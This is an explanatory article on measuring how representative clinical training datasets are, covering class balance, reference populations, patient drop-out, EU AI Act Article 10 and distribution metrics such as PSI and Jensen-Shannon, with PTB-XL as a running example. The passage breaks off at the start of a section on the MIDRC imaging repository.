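# Measuring whether a clinical training dataset is representative: class balance, granularity, size and variety

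## What it means for a clinical dataset to be representative

A clinical dataset is a collection of patient records, such as heart tracings, scans, laboratory results or hospital notes, that developers use to build and test a computer model for a medical task. It is representative to the extent that it reflects the patients on whom clinicians will use the model, the settings in which they treat them, and the decision the model should support. Because a model learns its behaviour from these records, one built in a large teaching hospital may work well there but badly in a rural practice with older patients and another manufacturer's machines. The European Union's AI Act requires sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems, but statisticians have not agreed on one definition of the word. Developers can still measure four properties of a dataset: its class balance (how evenly the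 records are spread over the outcomes the model must tell apart), its granularity (how detailed the records are), its size, and its variety (how diverse the patients, devices and sites are).

### How a model learns from patient records

Most clinical models learn from labelled examples. Each record pairs an input, like a heart tracing, with a label, usually a clinician's judgement such as "infarction" or "normal". The outcomes the model must tell apart are called its target classes. The model is a formula with anywhere from a few dozen to many millions of adjustable numbers. A training program runs each input through the formula, compares the prediction with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this until the error stops improving.

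Much of the later argument about representativeness comes down to that average. Suppose patients fall into groups, group *g* supplies *n_g* of the *n* records, and the model's mean error on that group is *E_g*. Training then pushes down

$$E = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} E_g$$

A group with 1% of the records carries 1% of the weight, so the program can lower *E* by doing slightly better on everyone else and worse on that group. A group with no records has no influence. The model may still work for those patients if their disease looks the same as everyone else's, but the data give no reason to expect that.

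Because a flexible model can memorise its training examples, developers hold back some records as test data and measure performance only on those. They often set aside other records, the validation data, for choosing between versions of the model. All of a patient's records have to go in the same set. If recordings of one person appear in both the training and test data, the model may recognise the person, making the test score too high.

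### The terms for describing performance

The target population is the patients and care settings in which clinicians will use the model, such as adults who arrive with chest pain at a city's emergency departments. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a given condition. If 100 of 1,000 of these emergency patients are having a heart attack (myocardial infarction), the prevalence of heart attack is 10%.

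Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, so a model that flags 80 of 100 such patients has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. If the model leaves 810 of 900 such patients unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Both figures depend on the alarm threshold the developers set.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it, regardless of the threshold. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An AUC of 0.85 means that if we pick one patient with an infarction and one without at random, the model gives the patient with the infarction the higher risk 85% of the time. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, among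 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have an infarction.

A model can have good discrimination and poor calibration. Halving every predicted risk doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUC stays the same, but a patient whose risk was correctly predicted as 20% is now given 10%. A model trained on data in which half the patients have the disease tends to predict risks that are too high in a clinic where only one in ten has it, though it may still rank patients just as well.

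### Three meanings of "representative"

The statistical use of "representative" goes back to Anders Kiær, the director of Norway's statistical office. In 1895, Kiær tried to persuade the International Statistical Institute in Berne that it was possible to learn about a population without counting all of it. *The First Controversy*, a Statistics Canada history, describes his proposal to study a part chosen carefully to reflect the whole in miniature. Kiær called this the "representative method".

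The term "representative sample" later took on several meanings, which the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. The first two papers list six: a bare assertion that the data are good, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a vague term that the writer later makes precise by describing the sampling. The full series lists nine, according to the course text *Statistics and language*.

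*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) found the same spread of notions in papers that introduced machine-learning datasets, 108 from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 32 from the computer-vision conference ICCV. Many papers used several notions at once. Coverage appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, and the miniature appeared in 14% and 31%. Twelve of the 140 papers simply asserted that their data were representative.

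Three of these meanings matter most for clinical data. A miniature has the same proportions as the target population. If 30% of the clinic's patients have diabetes, so do 30% of the patients in the dataset. Coverage means that every relevant kind of patient is present, in any proportion. A sample is free of selective forces when nothing about the patients affected their chance of being included, as in a lottery over the full patient list.

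A small invented example shows how they come apart. A chest-pain clinic wants 200 records, and its patients fall into four age bands.

| Age band | Share of the clinic's patients | Share of the band with infarction | Proportional sample | Even sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 5% | 80 | 50 |
| 50–69 | 40% | 10% | 80 | 50 |
| 70–84 | 19% | 20% | 38 | 50 |
| 85 and over | 1% | 30% | 2 | 50 |
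| All | 100% | 10.1% | 200 | 200 |

The proportional sample is a miniature of the clinic by age, and about 10% of its patients will have an infarction, as in the clinic. It fails on coverage because its two records from people aged 85 and over cannot include all four combinations of sex and infarction status. The even sample has room for all four, with about 15 infarctions expected in the oldest band. But it is a poor miniature, because a quarter of its patients are 85 or over, compared with 1% at the clinic, and about 16% have an infarction, compared with about 10%.

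If 1% of a clinic's patients are 85 or over, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of including none of them. Conversely, the clinic could recruit volunteers for a research visit until the sample matched its patients' age bands exactly, and still miss the frailest patients in each band because they stayed at home.

*Statistics and language* distinguishes uses of "representative" that describe the process that produced a sample, such as random selection, from uses that describe the sample itself. Hospital archives are seldom randomly selected, so developers who inherit one have to compare its records with the population, and they can do that only for traits that were recorded. A dataset also cannot match the population in every respect. Three age bands, two sexes and nine categories of race already make 54 groups, and each further trait multiplies that number until most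 groups are nearly empty.

Those 54 cells come from an experiment in which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the miniature with coverage. They used survey records of 195,665 working Californians and trained simple linear models to predict the logarithm of a person's income. In each of five rounds they held back a fifth of the people for testing and drew two kinds of training sample from the rest, each of 31,306 people. The miniature kept the population's proportions in all 54 cells. The coverage sample favoured people whose records resembled few others.

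On Californians, the miniature gave a lower mean squared error than the coverage sample (0.7915 against 0.8321) and nearly matched the full training data, which was five times larger and gave 0.7912. The coverage sample gave more equal results between groups. The gap in predicted income between White people and Native Americans, who make up 0.9% of the Californian data, was 0.16 with the coverage sample and 0.24 with the miniature. A measure that takes true income into account also showed a smaller gap with the coverage sample. When the Californian models were applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample gave the lower error in 41 of the 50, with an average gain of 4%.

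These results come from predicting income with a linear model, which is far simpler than the networks that read scans, so the sizes of the differences will not carry over to medicine. Their direction is what we would expect from the formula for average error. A miniature weights each group's errors as the home population does, which is ideal as long as the model is used only on that population. Coverage gives up some of that accuracy for protection when the patients change. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that sampling for coverage finds only groups whose records look different, and this applies to medicine too. If a minority's heart tracings resemble everybody else's, a method that looks for unusual tracings will miss them.

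A developer therefore has to say which meaning applies, based on the model's intended use. A model that estimates risk for one hospital's patients needs a dataset that is close to a miniature of that population, while coverage matters more for a model sold to hospitals across a continent.

### The METRIC framework and Metric Hub

Representativeness is one part of data quality, a field with about thirty years of literature and very unsettled vocabulary. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, set out to put it in order for medical training data. They screened 5,408 studies and kept 120, from which they extracted 461 different terms for aspects of quality. They then grouped the terms by meaning into 15 dimensions and the dimensions into five clusters:

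- measurement process: errors by devices and people, missing values, the credibility of the source
- timeliness: whether the data and their labels are recent enough for the task
- representativeness: whether the dataset reflects the patients for whom developers intend the model
- informativeness: whether the data convey what they should, clearly and without needless repetition
- consistency: whether formats, content and statistical make-up agree across the dataset

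Older frameworks for health records often left out representativeness because they judged one patient's record at a time. Representativeness matters only when someone uses many patients' records to draw conclusions about others. For the same reason, Schwabe and colleagues argue that nobody can assess it without knowing how the data will be used. In their examples, a dataset with no patients under 30 is defective if the model will serve people of all ages, and a CT scan is too coarse if its resolution does not show the tumour in question. They also put the representativeness dimensions among the six that developers should check first, but this ranking is their judgement, since research on how strongly each dimension affects a model is still under way.

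Schwabe and colleagues' cluster includes two requirements that can conflict, and the three meanings help to explain why. The dataset should represent the target population, which suggests a miniature of that population. It should also have target class balance, which they define as classes of similar size. No dataset can do both for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred. Here they favor the needs of training, since it may help to overrepresent rare classes on purpose.

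The framework listed what to assess but not how to measure it. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) supplies the measures. Twenty researchers from several countries collected 60 metrics in repeated rounds of proposal and review. They wrote a card for each metric with its formula, value range and known pitfalls, and drew decision trees that lead from the type of data and task to a suitable metric. They also revised the framework, turning many subdimensions into dimensions for a total of 26, and assigned metrics to the 14 that can be assessed mostly with numbers. Four of those 14 belong to representativeness: target class balance, granularity, dataset size and variety.

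The 2024 framework defines coverage more strictly than Kruskal and Mosteller use the term. It requires each relevant subgroup to contain varied records and all target classes. The quantitative list does not include coverage, so coverage needs a separate check.

### Why measure the data and not the model

Becker and colleagues object to the common practice of judging a dataset by the score of a model trained on it, because the score also depends on the model's design, its settings and the training process. A poor result may come from a badly chosen model trained on sound records.

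A good test result can be misleading, because the test records usually come from the same source as the training records and share their gaps. Suppose a model detects 90% of infarctions in men and 60% in women, and four in five infarction patients in the dataset are men. On a test set drawn from that dataset, its sensitivity will be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. In a hospital where half the infarction patients are women, the same model will detect 75%. Comparing the share of women among infarction patients in the dataset and in the hospital would have revealed the mismatch before training.

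Judging a dataset by model scores can also make an improved dataset look worse. If a developer adds rare and difficult cases, the average score may drop even though the model becomes more useful on the ward. And a high score may come from a shortcut, meaning the model relies on a feature, such as a scanner mark, that happens to correlate with the diagnosis in this dataset but is unrelated to the disease.

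Counting patients can show that women are scarce in a dataset, but it can't show whether this lowers the model's sensitivity for them by 30 points or not at all. Only testing the model on women can settle that, so Becker and colleagues want data measurements alongside model testing.

### The running example: PTB-XL

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard clinical ECG has 12 leads, each giving a different view of the same heartbeat. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 of these recordings, each ten seconds long, from 18,885 patients. Staff at 51 sites made them between 1989 and 1996 on 11 types of device, all from Schiller. The patients' median age is 62, and 52% are male.

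The dataset is named after the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, where several of the METRIC and Metric Hub researchers also work. Its labels are drawn from 71 standard statements about the recording. The diagnostic statements fall into five broad classes: normal, myocardial infarction, ST/T change (an alteration in one part of the heartbeat's curve), conduction disturbance, and hypertrophy (a thickening of the heart muscle). A recording can belong to several classes. Up to two cardiologists annotated each recording, but documentation from the 1990s is incomplete, and Wagner and colleagues can confirm human validation for only 73.7% of recordings.

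PTB-XL comes divided into ten parts, eight for training, one for validation and one for testing. The division keeps all recordings of a patient together, which matters because 2,127 patients have more than one. It also makes the test part resemble the training part as closely as possible in diagnosis, age and sex. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it means that a high test score is only weak evidence of how an algorithm would perform on patients unlike those in PTB-XL.

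The population those patients represent is unclear. Wagner and colleagues warn that the class frequencies reflect how the data were assembled, not how common the diseases are. Becker and colleagues call PTB-XL representative of machine-learning applications in cardiology, but they mean a typical case, in Kruskal and Mosteller's sense, and do not name a patient population. The record count also depends on the release. By 2022 the team had removed 38 duplicate recordings, leaving 21,799 from 18,869 patients (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022). Metric Hub uses the original 21,837 recordings.

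To see whether their metrics respond to known defects, Becker and colleagues cut three altered subsets out of PTB-XL:

| Subset | What they changed | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4,000 men and 1,000 women, drawn at random | 5,000 |
| Device | recordings from a single device, the CS-12 | 4,048 |
| Diagnosis | 250 normal recordings and 4,750 from other classes | 5,000 |

They picked the CS-12 because its signals had the highest average entropy among devices with more than 1,000 recordings. Entropy measures irregularity, and they used it as a stand-in for noise. They then computed the same metrics on the full dataset and on each subset.

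The design can show whether a measure changes when someone degrades the property it should track, but not whether that change matters to patients, because the researchers trained no model on the subsets. Each subset also has less than a quarter of the original records, so size changes along with the intended property. Restricting the data to one device may also change the mix of ages and diagnoses, because each device is used in particular clinics with particular patients. None of the three subsets is inherently unrepresentative. For a hospital where four in five patients are men, the sex subset would resemble the patient population more closely than the original dataset does.

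## Stating the intended population and finding reference figures

In PTB-XL, 52% of the patients are male. Whether that is representative depends on where a hospital plans to use the model. Becker and colleagues measure variety and class balance partly by comparing the dataset with a reference distribution, which is the expected make-up of the target population by age, sex, diagnosis and so on. The developer has to supply this distribution, so they first write down who the intended patients are and then look for figures about them.

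### From intended use to a list of variables

"The software detects heart attacks from ECGs" is too vague to define the intended population. It covers both a paramedic's recording of a 45-year-old with chest pain and a routine check on an 80-year-old before a hip operation. A usable version would be: "The software analyses the first 12-lead ECG of adults who arrive with chest pain at any of six named emergency departments, and alerts the doctor to a possible heart attack before the blood results are back." Almost every phrase in this version describes something that can be counted.

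| Variable | What the statement fixes | Figure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Age | adults, with no upper limit | share of chest-pain arrivals in each age band |
| Sex | everyone | share of women in each age band |
| Ethnicity | everyone | share of each group, in the categories the hospitals use |
| Severity | anyone with chest pain, including mild pain | share arriving by ambulance, share with infarction |
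| Care setting | six emergency departments, first ECG | share of arrivals at each department |
| Device | the machines these departments own | share of recordings from each model |
| Period | from the launch date onwards | figures for the latest complete year |

The timing of the clinical decision matters as much as the choice of patients. A cardiology ward may have plenty of ECGs from patients with infarction, but other doctors have already selected those patients, and many of the recordings were made after treatment. The recordings can match the stated population on age and sex and still show a different stage of the disease.

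PTB-XL's recordings are decades old and come from a single manufacturer's machines, so no calculation is needed to see that the dataset fails on the period and device rows. Since the 1990s, doctors have changed how they treat infarction and which blood tests they use to confirm it. A developer might still train on PTB-XL, but would need newer recordings from the six departments to find out whether the model works there.

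### How patients drop out on the way to the dataset

People who fall ill must pass through several steps before they appear in a dataset, and some drop out at each one. Suppose that 12,500 adults a year in a district have chest pain that a doctor should assess.

| Stage | Under 75 | 75 and over | Share aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have chest pain that needs assessment | 10,000 | 2,500 | 20.0% |
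| Reach an emergency department | 8,000 | 1,750 | 17.9% |
| Have a digital ECG on file | 7,200 | 1,400 | 16.3% |
| Agree to research use | 5,760 | 840 | 12.7% |
| Meet the study's inclusion rules | 5,184 | 588 | 10.2% |
| Have a confirmed diagnosis as a label | 3,888 | 294 | 7.0% |

The study loses older people at each step for different reasons. Some die at home or live too far from a hospital. Some are too unwell for a good recording, or have dementia and nobody to consent for them. The study excludes people with pacemakers, who are mostly old. If the researchers accept a diagnosis only after a catheter examination of the heart's arteries, they also lose the frail patients whose doctors avoid that procedure.

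No single step removes more than half of the older patients, but the losses multiply. The share of older patients who make it into the dataset is

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 \times 0.50 = 11.8\%$$

compared with 38.9% of the younger ones.

The intended use determines which row is the reference. For software used in emergency departments, it is the second row, so the dataset's 7.0% should be compared with 17.9%. The absence of people who never arrived is not a defect in this dataset, because the software won't be used on them. If the company later sells the software to ambulance crews or family doctors, some of those people will join the target population and the reference will have to change.

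The last step can also bias the sample within an age group. Suppose doctors mostly send older patients for the catheter examination when an infarction looks obvious. Of the 294 older patients with a label, 100 had an infarction, or 34%. Of the 294 without one, only 30 did, so the true rate among older patients is 130 in 588, or 22%. The dataset then has too few older patients, too high a rate of infarction among them, and too many easy cases. Weighting the 294 labelled records more heavily would correct only the first fault.

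Developers who collect their own data can count patients by group at every stage and see where a fix would help most. Here, better labelling would help most. If the researchers confirmed the diagnosis in 75% of the older patients, as they do in the younger ones, they would gain 147 records, and the older group's share would rise from 7.0% to 10.2%. A developer who inherits an archive usually has only the final counts. Asking the hospital for the earlier counts is still worthwhile, because the final counts can't show whether patients dropped out of the dataset at random.

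### Choosing the source of the reference figures

A national census is the easiest source to find, but it is often the wrong one to use. Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, becomes much more frequent with age. The example below uses a model that estimates stroke risk in people with the condition, and invented figures for a town of 100,000 adults.

| Age band | Adults in the town | Share with atrial fibrillation | Patients | Share of all adults | Share of all patients |
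|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 55,000 | 0.2% | 110 | 55% | 4.5% |
| 50–69 | 30,000 | 2% | 600 | 30% | 24.5% |
| 70–84 | 12,000 | 10% | 1,200 | 12% | 49.0% |
| 85 and over | 3,000 | 18% | 540 | 3% | 22.0% |
| All | 100,000 | 2.45% | 2,450 | 100% | 100% |

A dataset of 1,000 patients that matched the census would contain 550 people under 50 and 30 aged 85 or over. Among 1,000 patients treated by the model's users, about 45 would be under 50 and 220 would be 85 or over. The mismatch also distorts the test result. If the model puts 5% of patients in the youngest age band in the wrong risk category, and 8%, 12% and 20% in the three successively older bands, its error rate is 7.2% on the dataset that matches the census and 12.5% on the town's actual patients.

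The census would be a reasonable reference for a different model that screens every adult in the town for the condition. Even then, it describes the people invited to screening, and those who attend may be younger and healthier.

A disease registry, which lists the people in an area who have a given diagnosis, matches the stroke model's intended population much more closely. It includes patients who never go to hospital but omits undiagnosed people. This omission matters little for the stroke model, which doctors will use on diagnosed patients, but it matters a lot for a screening model, which is meant to find undiagnosed people.

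Hospital admission figures are detailed and recent, but they count stays rather than people, so someone admitted four times in a year appears four times. They also leave out everyone sent home from the emergency department. This is a serious gap for the chest-pain software, because most people with chest pain have no infarction and many go home the same day.

The best source of reference figures is usually a random sample of patients from the site where clinicians will use the model. The developer lists everyone who met the intended-use statement in the past year, picks some of them at random, and looks up the variables for each. Unlike public statistics, the sample follows the statement's own definitions. Its weakness is its small size. With 400 patients, a group that makes up 20% of the sample has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A group with four patients in the sample,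 or 1%, could make up anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5% of the real population. For rare groups, a registry or several years of admissions may give a steadier figure, even if it describes slightly different people. The developer also has to draw a new sample for each hospital, and a chain of fifty clinics will not do this at every clinic. A developer might then sample a few clinics that differ as much as possible and use public figures for the rest.

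A developer often needs more than one reference distribution. At the chest-pain clinic in the previous section, patients under 50 made up 40% of arrivals but only about 20% of those with infarction, while patients aged 70 to 84 made up 19% of arrivals and 38% of infarctions. An infarction class with the same age mix as all arrivals would therefore include too many patients under 50 and too few aged 70 to 84. The developer needs the age mix of all arrivals and, separately, the age mix within each target class.

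Each reference figure should include its source, its year and the number of patients it is based on. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a gap between the dataset and the reference comes from the dataset or from an outdated or unreliable reference.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes much of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom clinicians will use the system, and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which they will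 use it. For systems that involve no training, the rules cover only the test data.

The article gives no number and does not define "sufficiently". The European Commission's summary, which is not legally binding, omits the qualifier. The article also does not settle whether the data should mirror the target population or only cover its groups. The reference to groups suggests coverage, while the reference to the setting suggests similarity to the place of use. The article seems to allow a developer to overrepresent a rare disease deliberately, as long as the intended purpose justifies it. Datasets may also meet the requirement in combination, so a company with urban recordings can add a rural collection.

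Article 10 is more concrete about process. Providers, the companies that develop the system or put their name to it, must state what they assume the data measure and represent. They must assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps and ways to close them. A developer who has written a population statement and counted the losses has already done much of this.

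These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for one group of high-risk systems and from August 2027 for the group that includes medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed on 8 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were running late. It did not change the core requirements of Article 10.

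Article 10 of the AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, including medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. For products under Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and lawmakers have to write its requirements into the product's own law. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move the Section A laws to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* reported at the time, but the final regulation moved only the machinery law. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so Article 10 will apply to those that are high-risk, broadly the devices that need an outside body's approval.

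However, the European Union also added a paragraph to Article 2 that allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 10, where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The limit may not lower the overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which systems and requirements are affected. For clinical datasets, any limit on Article 10 will depend on whether medical device law requires as much of training data as Article 10 does.

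That law is changing. The Commission proposed a reform of the medical device and diagnostics regulations in December 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal. The TÜV-Verband, whose member companies inspect products, objects that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). A company that plans to launch a device in 2028 therefore doesn't know exactly which text will govern its data. The safest course is to prepare for Article 10 as it stands, since sound testing requires the population statement and reference figures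 anyway.

A high-risk device already on the market before 2 August 2028 falls under the new rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So for some years hospitals will use both devices that meet Article 10 and older ones that were not required to.

China has gone further and set a standard for the dataset itself. The standard, YY/T 1833, has 17 quality characteristics and an audit, and *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mandatory for registering an AI device with the country's regulator. Tian and colleagues also warn against treating compliance as a property of the data. They count a representative dataset, a model that has learned well from it, a model that helps patients and a product that meets the rules as separate achievements.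 An approved device may have passed its audit with data from patients quite unlike those of the hospital that buys it.

### What dataset documentation leaves out

A reviewer checking a dataset against a population depends on what the dataset's creators wrote down. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Its creators first published it without a datasheet, the recommended structured description of a dataset's origins and contents. Some of them later helped to write one, but the original dataset does not link to it, so a developer can download the images and never learn that the datasheet exists.

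To close such gaps, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues built a database that links 16 public imaging datasets to 24 later additions, such as reports of shortcuts or extra annotations. It covers only skin lesions and chest X-rays so far, and nobody yet checks the quality of what contributors add.

*No Patient Left Behind* (San José Sánchez, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found similar weaknesses in three open databases of intensive-care patients. Most described their contents, in varying depth, but their makers did little to identify the limits of the context in which they had collected the data. This is one student's judgement of three databases, so it shows what to look for but not how common the problem is.

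Privacy concerns partly explain why dataset makers leave out patient details. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness checks need details such as age and ethnicity, but each added detail makes patients easier to identify, even in anonymised records. Dataset makers can often avoid this conflict by publishing counts instead of individual values, provided that they merge or suppress cells with only a few patients. A table of counts for each combination of age band, sex and diagnosis is enough for most comparisons with a reference population.

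### When nobody recorded a variable

When a trait such as ethnicity is missing for some patients, developers may be tempted to drop it from the comparison or assume that those patients resemble the rest. That assumption can make the estimate of a group's share very inaccurate. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients, staff recorded ethnicity for 7,000, and 350 of those (5%) belong to a certain minority. The other 3,000 might include none of its members or consist of them entirely, so the minority's true share of the dataset is between 3.5% and 33.5%.

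Checking a sample against the source quickly narrows this range. If the hospital checks a random 200 of the 3,000 patients without an entry and finds that 24 (12%) belong to the minority, the best estimate for the whole dataset becomes 7.1%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 9%. The check also shows that the gaps were not random, since the minority was more than twice as common among patients without an entry as among those with one.

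Guessing the trait from a surname or postcode is cheaper but works badly for small groups. For example, a minority might make up 5% of patients, and a guessing rule might recognise 70% of its members but wrongly include 5% of everyone else. The rule would then label 8.25% of patients as members, and more than half of those labels would be wrong. Testing a model on the labelled patients would mostly measure its performance on people outside the minority.

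European data protection law treats ethnic origin as a sensitive category, and developers sometimes cite this as the reason for not collecting it. Under Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in the 2026 amendment, providers of high-risk systems may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data secure, give no other party access, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Before deleting the data, a provider should record the resulting counts and test results in the dataset's documentation.

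If nobody recorded the variable for any patient and the hospital can no longer identify the people, as is common with old public archives, no analysis of the archive will recover it. The developer can then collect a new test set at the intended site, record the variable from the start, and measure the model's performance for each group. The make-up of the training data remains unknown, but the developer learns whether the model works for those patients, which is more urgent. Until that test is done, the documentation should list the variable as unknown, and the intended-use statement should not claim that the model suits every group.

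## Comparing the patients in the dataset with the intended population

Once developers have reference figures, they can measure how far the dataset departs from them. For example, one of the altered PTB-XL subsets that Becker and colleagues made has 4,000 men and 1,000 women. Suppose the hospital's patients are half men and half women.

### The representation ratio

The most direct measure divides a group's share of the dataset, *p_g*, by its share of the population, *q_g*:

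$$r_g = \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

For women the ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and for men it is 1.6. A ratio of 1 is an exact match, and a ratio of 0 means the group is missing from the dataset. The maximum is 1/*q_g*, reached when the dataset contains only that group. This maximum is 2 for a group that makes up half the population and 100 for a group that makes up 1%, so high ratios are hard to compare between large and small groups.

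Researchers who study clinical trials call this the participation-to-prevalence ratio, and they often treat values between 0.8 and 1.2 as a match. It is the right choice for questions about a particular group, because it shows which groups are underrepresented and by how much. However, it is unstable for small groups. As the previous section showed, if a group has four patients in a reference sample of 400, its true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. If that group makes up 0.5% of the dataset, its ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7.

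### Scores for a whole variable

A variable such as ethnicity may have a dozen groups, and a dozen ratios are hard to compare between datasets or track over time. Four common measures each reduce these ratios to one number.

Banks made the population stability index (PSI) popular. They use it to check whether today's borrowers still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. Its formula is

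$$\text{PSI} = \sum_g (p_g - q_g)\,\ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

Each term multiplies the gap between the two shares by the logarithm of the representation ratio. Both factors always have the same sign, so the terms cannot cancel out. In the example, men contribute 0.3 × ln 1.6 = 0.14 and women contribute −0.3 × ln 0.4 = 0.27, for a total of 0.42. PSI is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, *m_g* = (*p_g* + *q_g*)/2:

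$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{m_g} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_g q_g \ln\frac{q_g}{m_g}$$

Here the averages are 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. The first sum is 0.054 and the second 0.047, so the divergence is 0.051. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, or 0.23. With natural logarithms, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Some software uses base-2 logarithms instead, so the divergence and the distance both range from 0 to 1. The same dataset then has a distance of 0.27, so a reported figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the base.

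The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is meant for quantities with an order, such as age or blood pressure. For every value *x*, it takes the share of the dataset at or below *x*, written *F*(*x*), and the share of the population at or below *x*, written *G*(*x*), and keeps the largest gap:

$$D_{KS} = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

The statistic ranges from 0 to 1. If 50% of a dataset's patients are under 70 and 80% of the clinic's are, it is at least 0.30.

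The chi-squared test works with counts. If *O_g* is the number of records observed in a group and *E_g* the number expected from the population shares, then

$$\chi^2 = \sum_g \frac{(O_g - E_g)^2}{E_g}$$

With 5,000 records, we would expect 2,500 men and 2,500 women. Each actual count differs from this by 1,500, so the statistic is 1,500²/2,500 + 1,500²/2,500 = 1,800. Software uses the statistic to calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the records were a random draw from the population. Becker and colleagues advise against the test when any expected count is below 5.

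| Measure | Range | 4,000 men and 1,000 women against a 50/50 population | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation ratio | 0 to 1/*q_g* | 0.4 for women, 1.6 for men | finding which group is short |
| PSI | 0 to infinity | 0.42 | categories, when a change in a rare group matters |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0 to 0.83 (natural logarithm) or 1 (base 2) | 0.23 or 0.27 | categories with rare or empty groups |
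| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0 to 1 | not meaningful, since sex has no order | age, laboratory values |
| Chi-squared statistic | 0 to infinity | 1,800 | asking whether chance could explain a gap in a small sample |

The division between categories and ordered quantities follows *As if sand were stone* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2020), a study of how to judge the data behind medical AI. The paper recommends chi-squared for categories and Kolmogorov-Smirnov for ordered or continuous variables, and describes divergences, such as PSI and Jensen-Shannon, as better suited to discrete data.

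### How a small group can dominate the score

The chest-pain clinic's even sample, with 50 patients in each of four age bands, shows how a group that is rare in the population affects the measures.

| Age band | Clinic | Even sample | Ratio | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 50–69 | 40% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 70–84 | 19% | 25% | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 85 and over | 1% | 25% | 25 | 0.77 |

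The PSI is 0.93, more than twice that of the subset with four men to every woman, and the oldest band accounts for 83% of it. The developer overrepresented the oldest patients on purpose. The high PSI reflects a large departure from the clinic's proportions, but it doesn't show whether the dataset has too many or too few patients from a scarce group.

Suppose now that only 0.1% of the clinic's patients are 85 or over, with the difference added to the age band below. PSI rises from 0.93 to 1.53, while the Jensen-Shannon distance only rises from 0.30 to 0.32. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same contrast in lending, where a single income bracket with few people in it can dominate PSI and cause false alarms. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays stable because it has an upper limit, which also makes it less sensitive to real shifts.

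PSI and Jensen-Shannon also ignore the order of age bands. Suppose a population has a quarter of its patients in each of four bands. A dataset with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, from youngest to oldest, is younger overall, while one with 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% has no clear trend. Both have a PSI of 0.04, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.10 for the first and 0.05 for the second, because gaps in neighbouring bands add up when they are in the same direction.

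### Tracking a repository over time: MIDRC

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a US repository that collects scans from many hospitals, originally for research on COVID-19. Its researchers used the Jensen-Shannon distance, with base-2 logarithms, to track how closely the demographics of its patients matched those of the intended population from August 2021, when contributors began sending data. By April 2023, nine sites had supplied scans from more than 55,000 patients.

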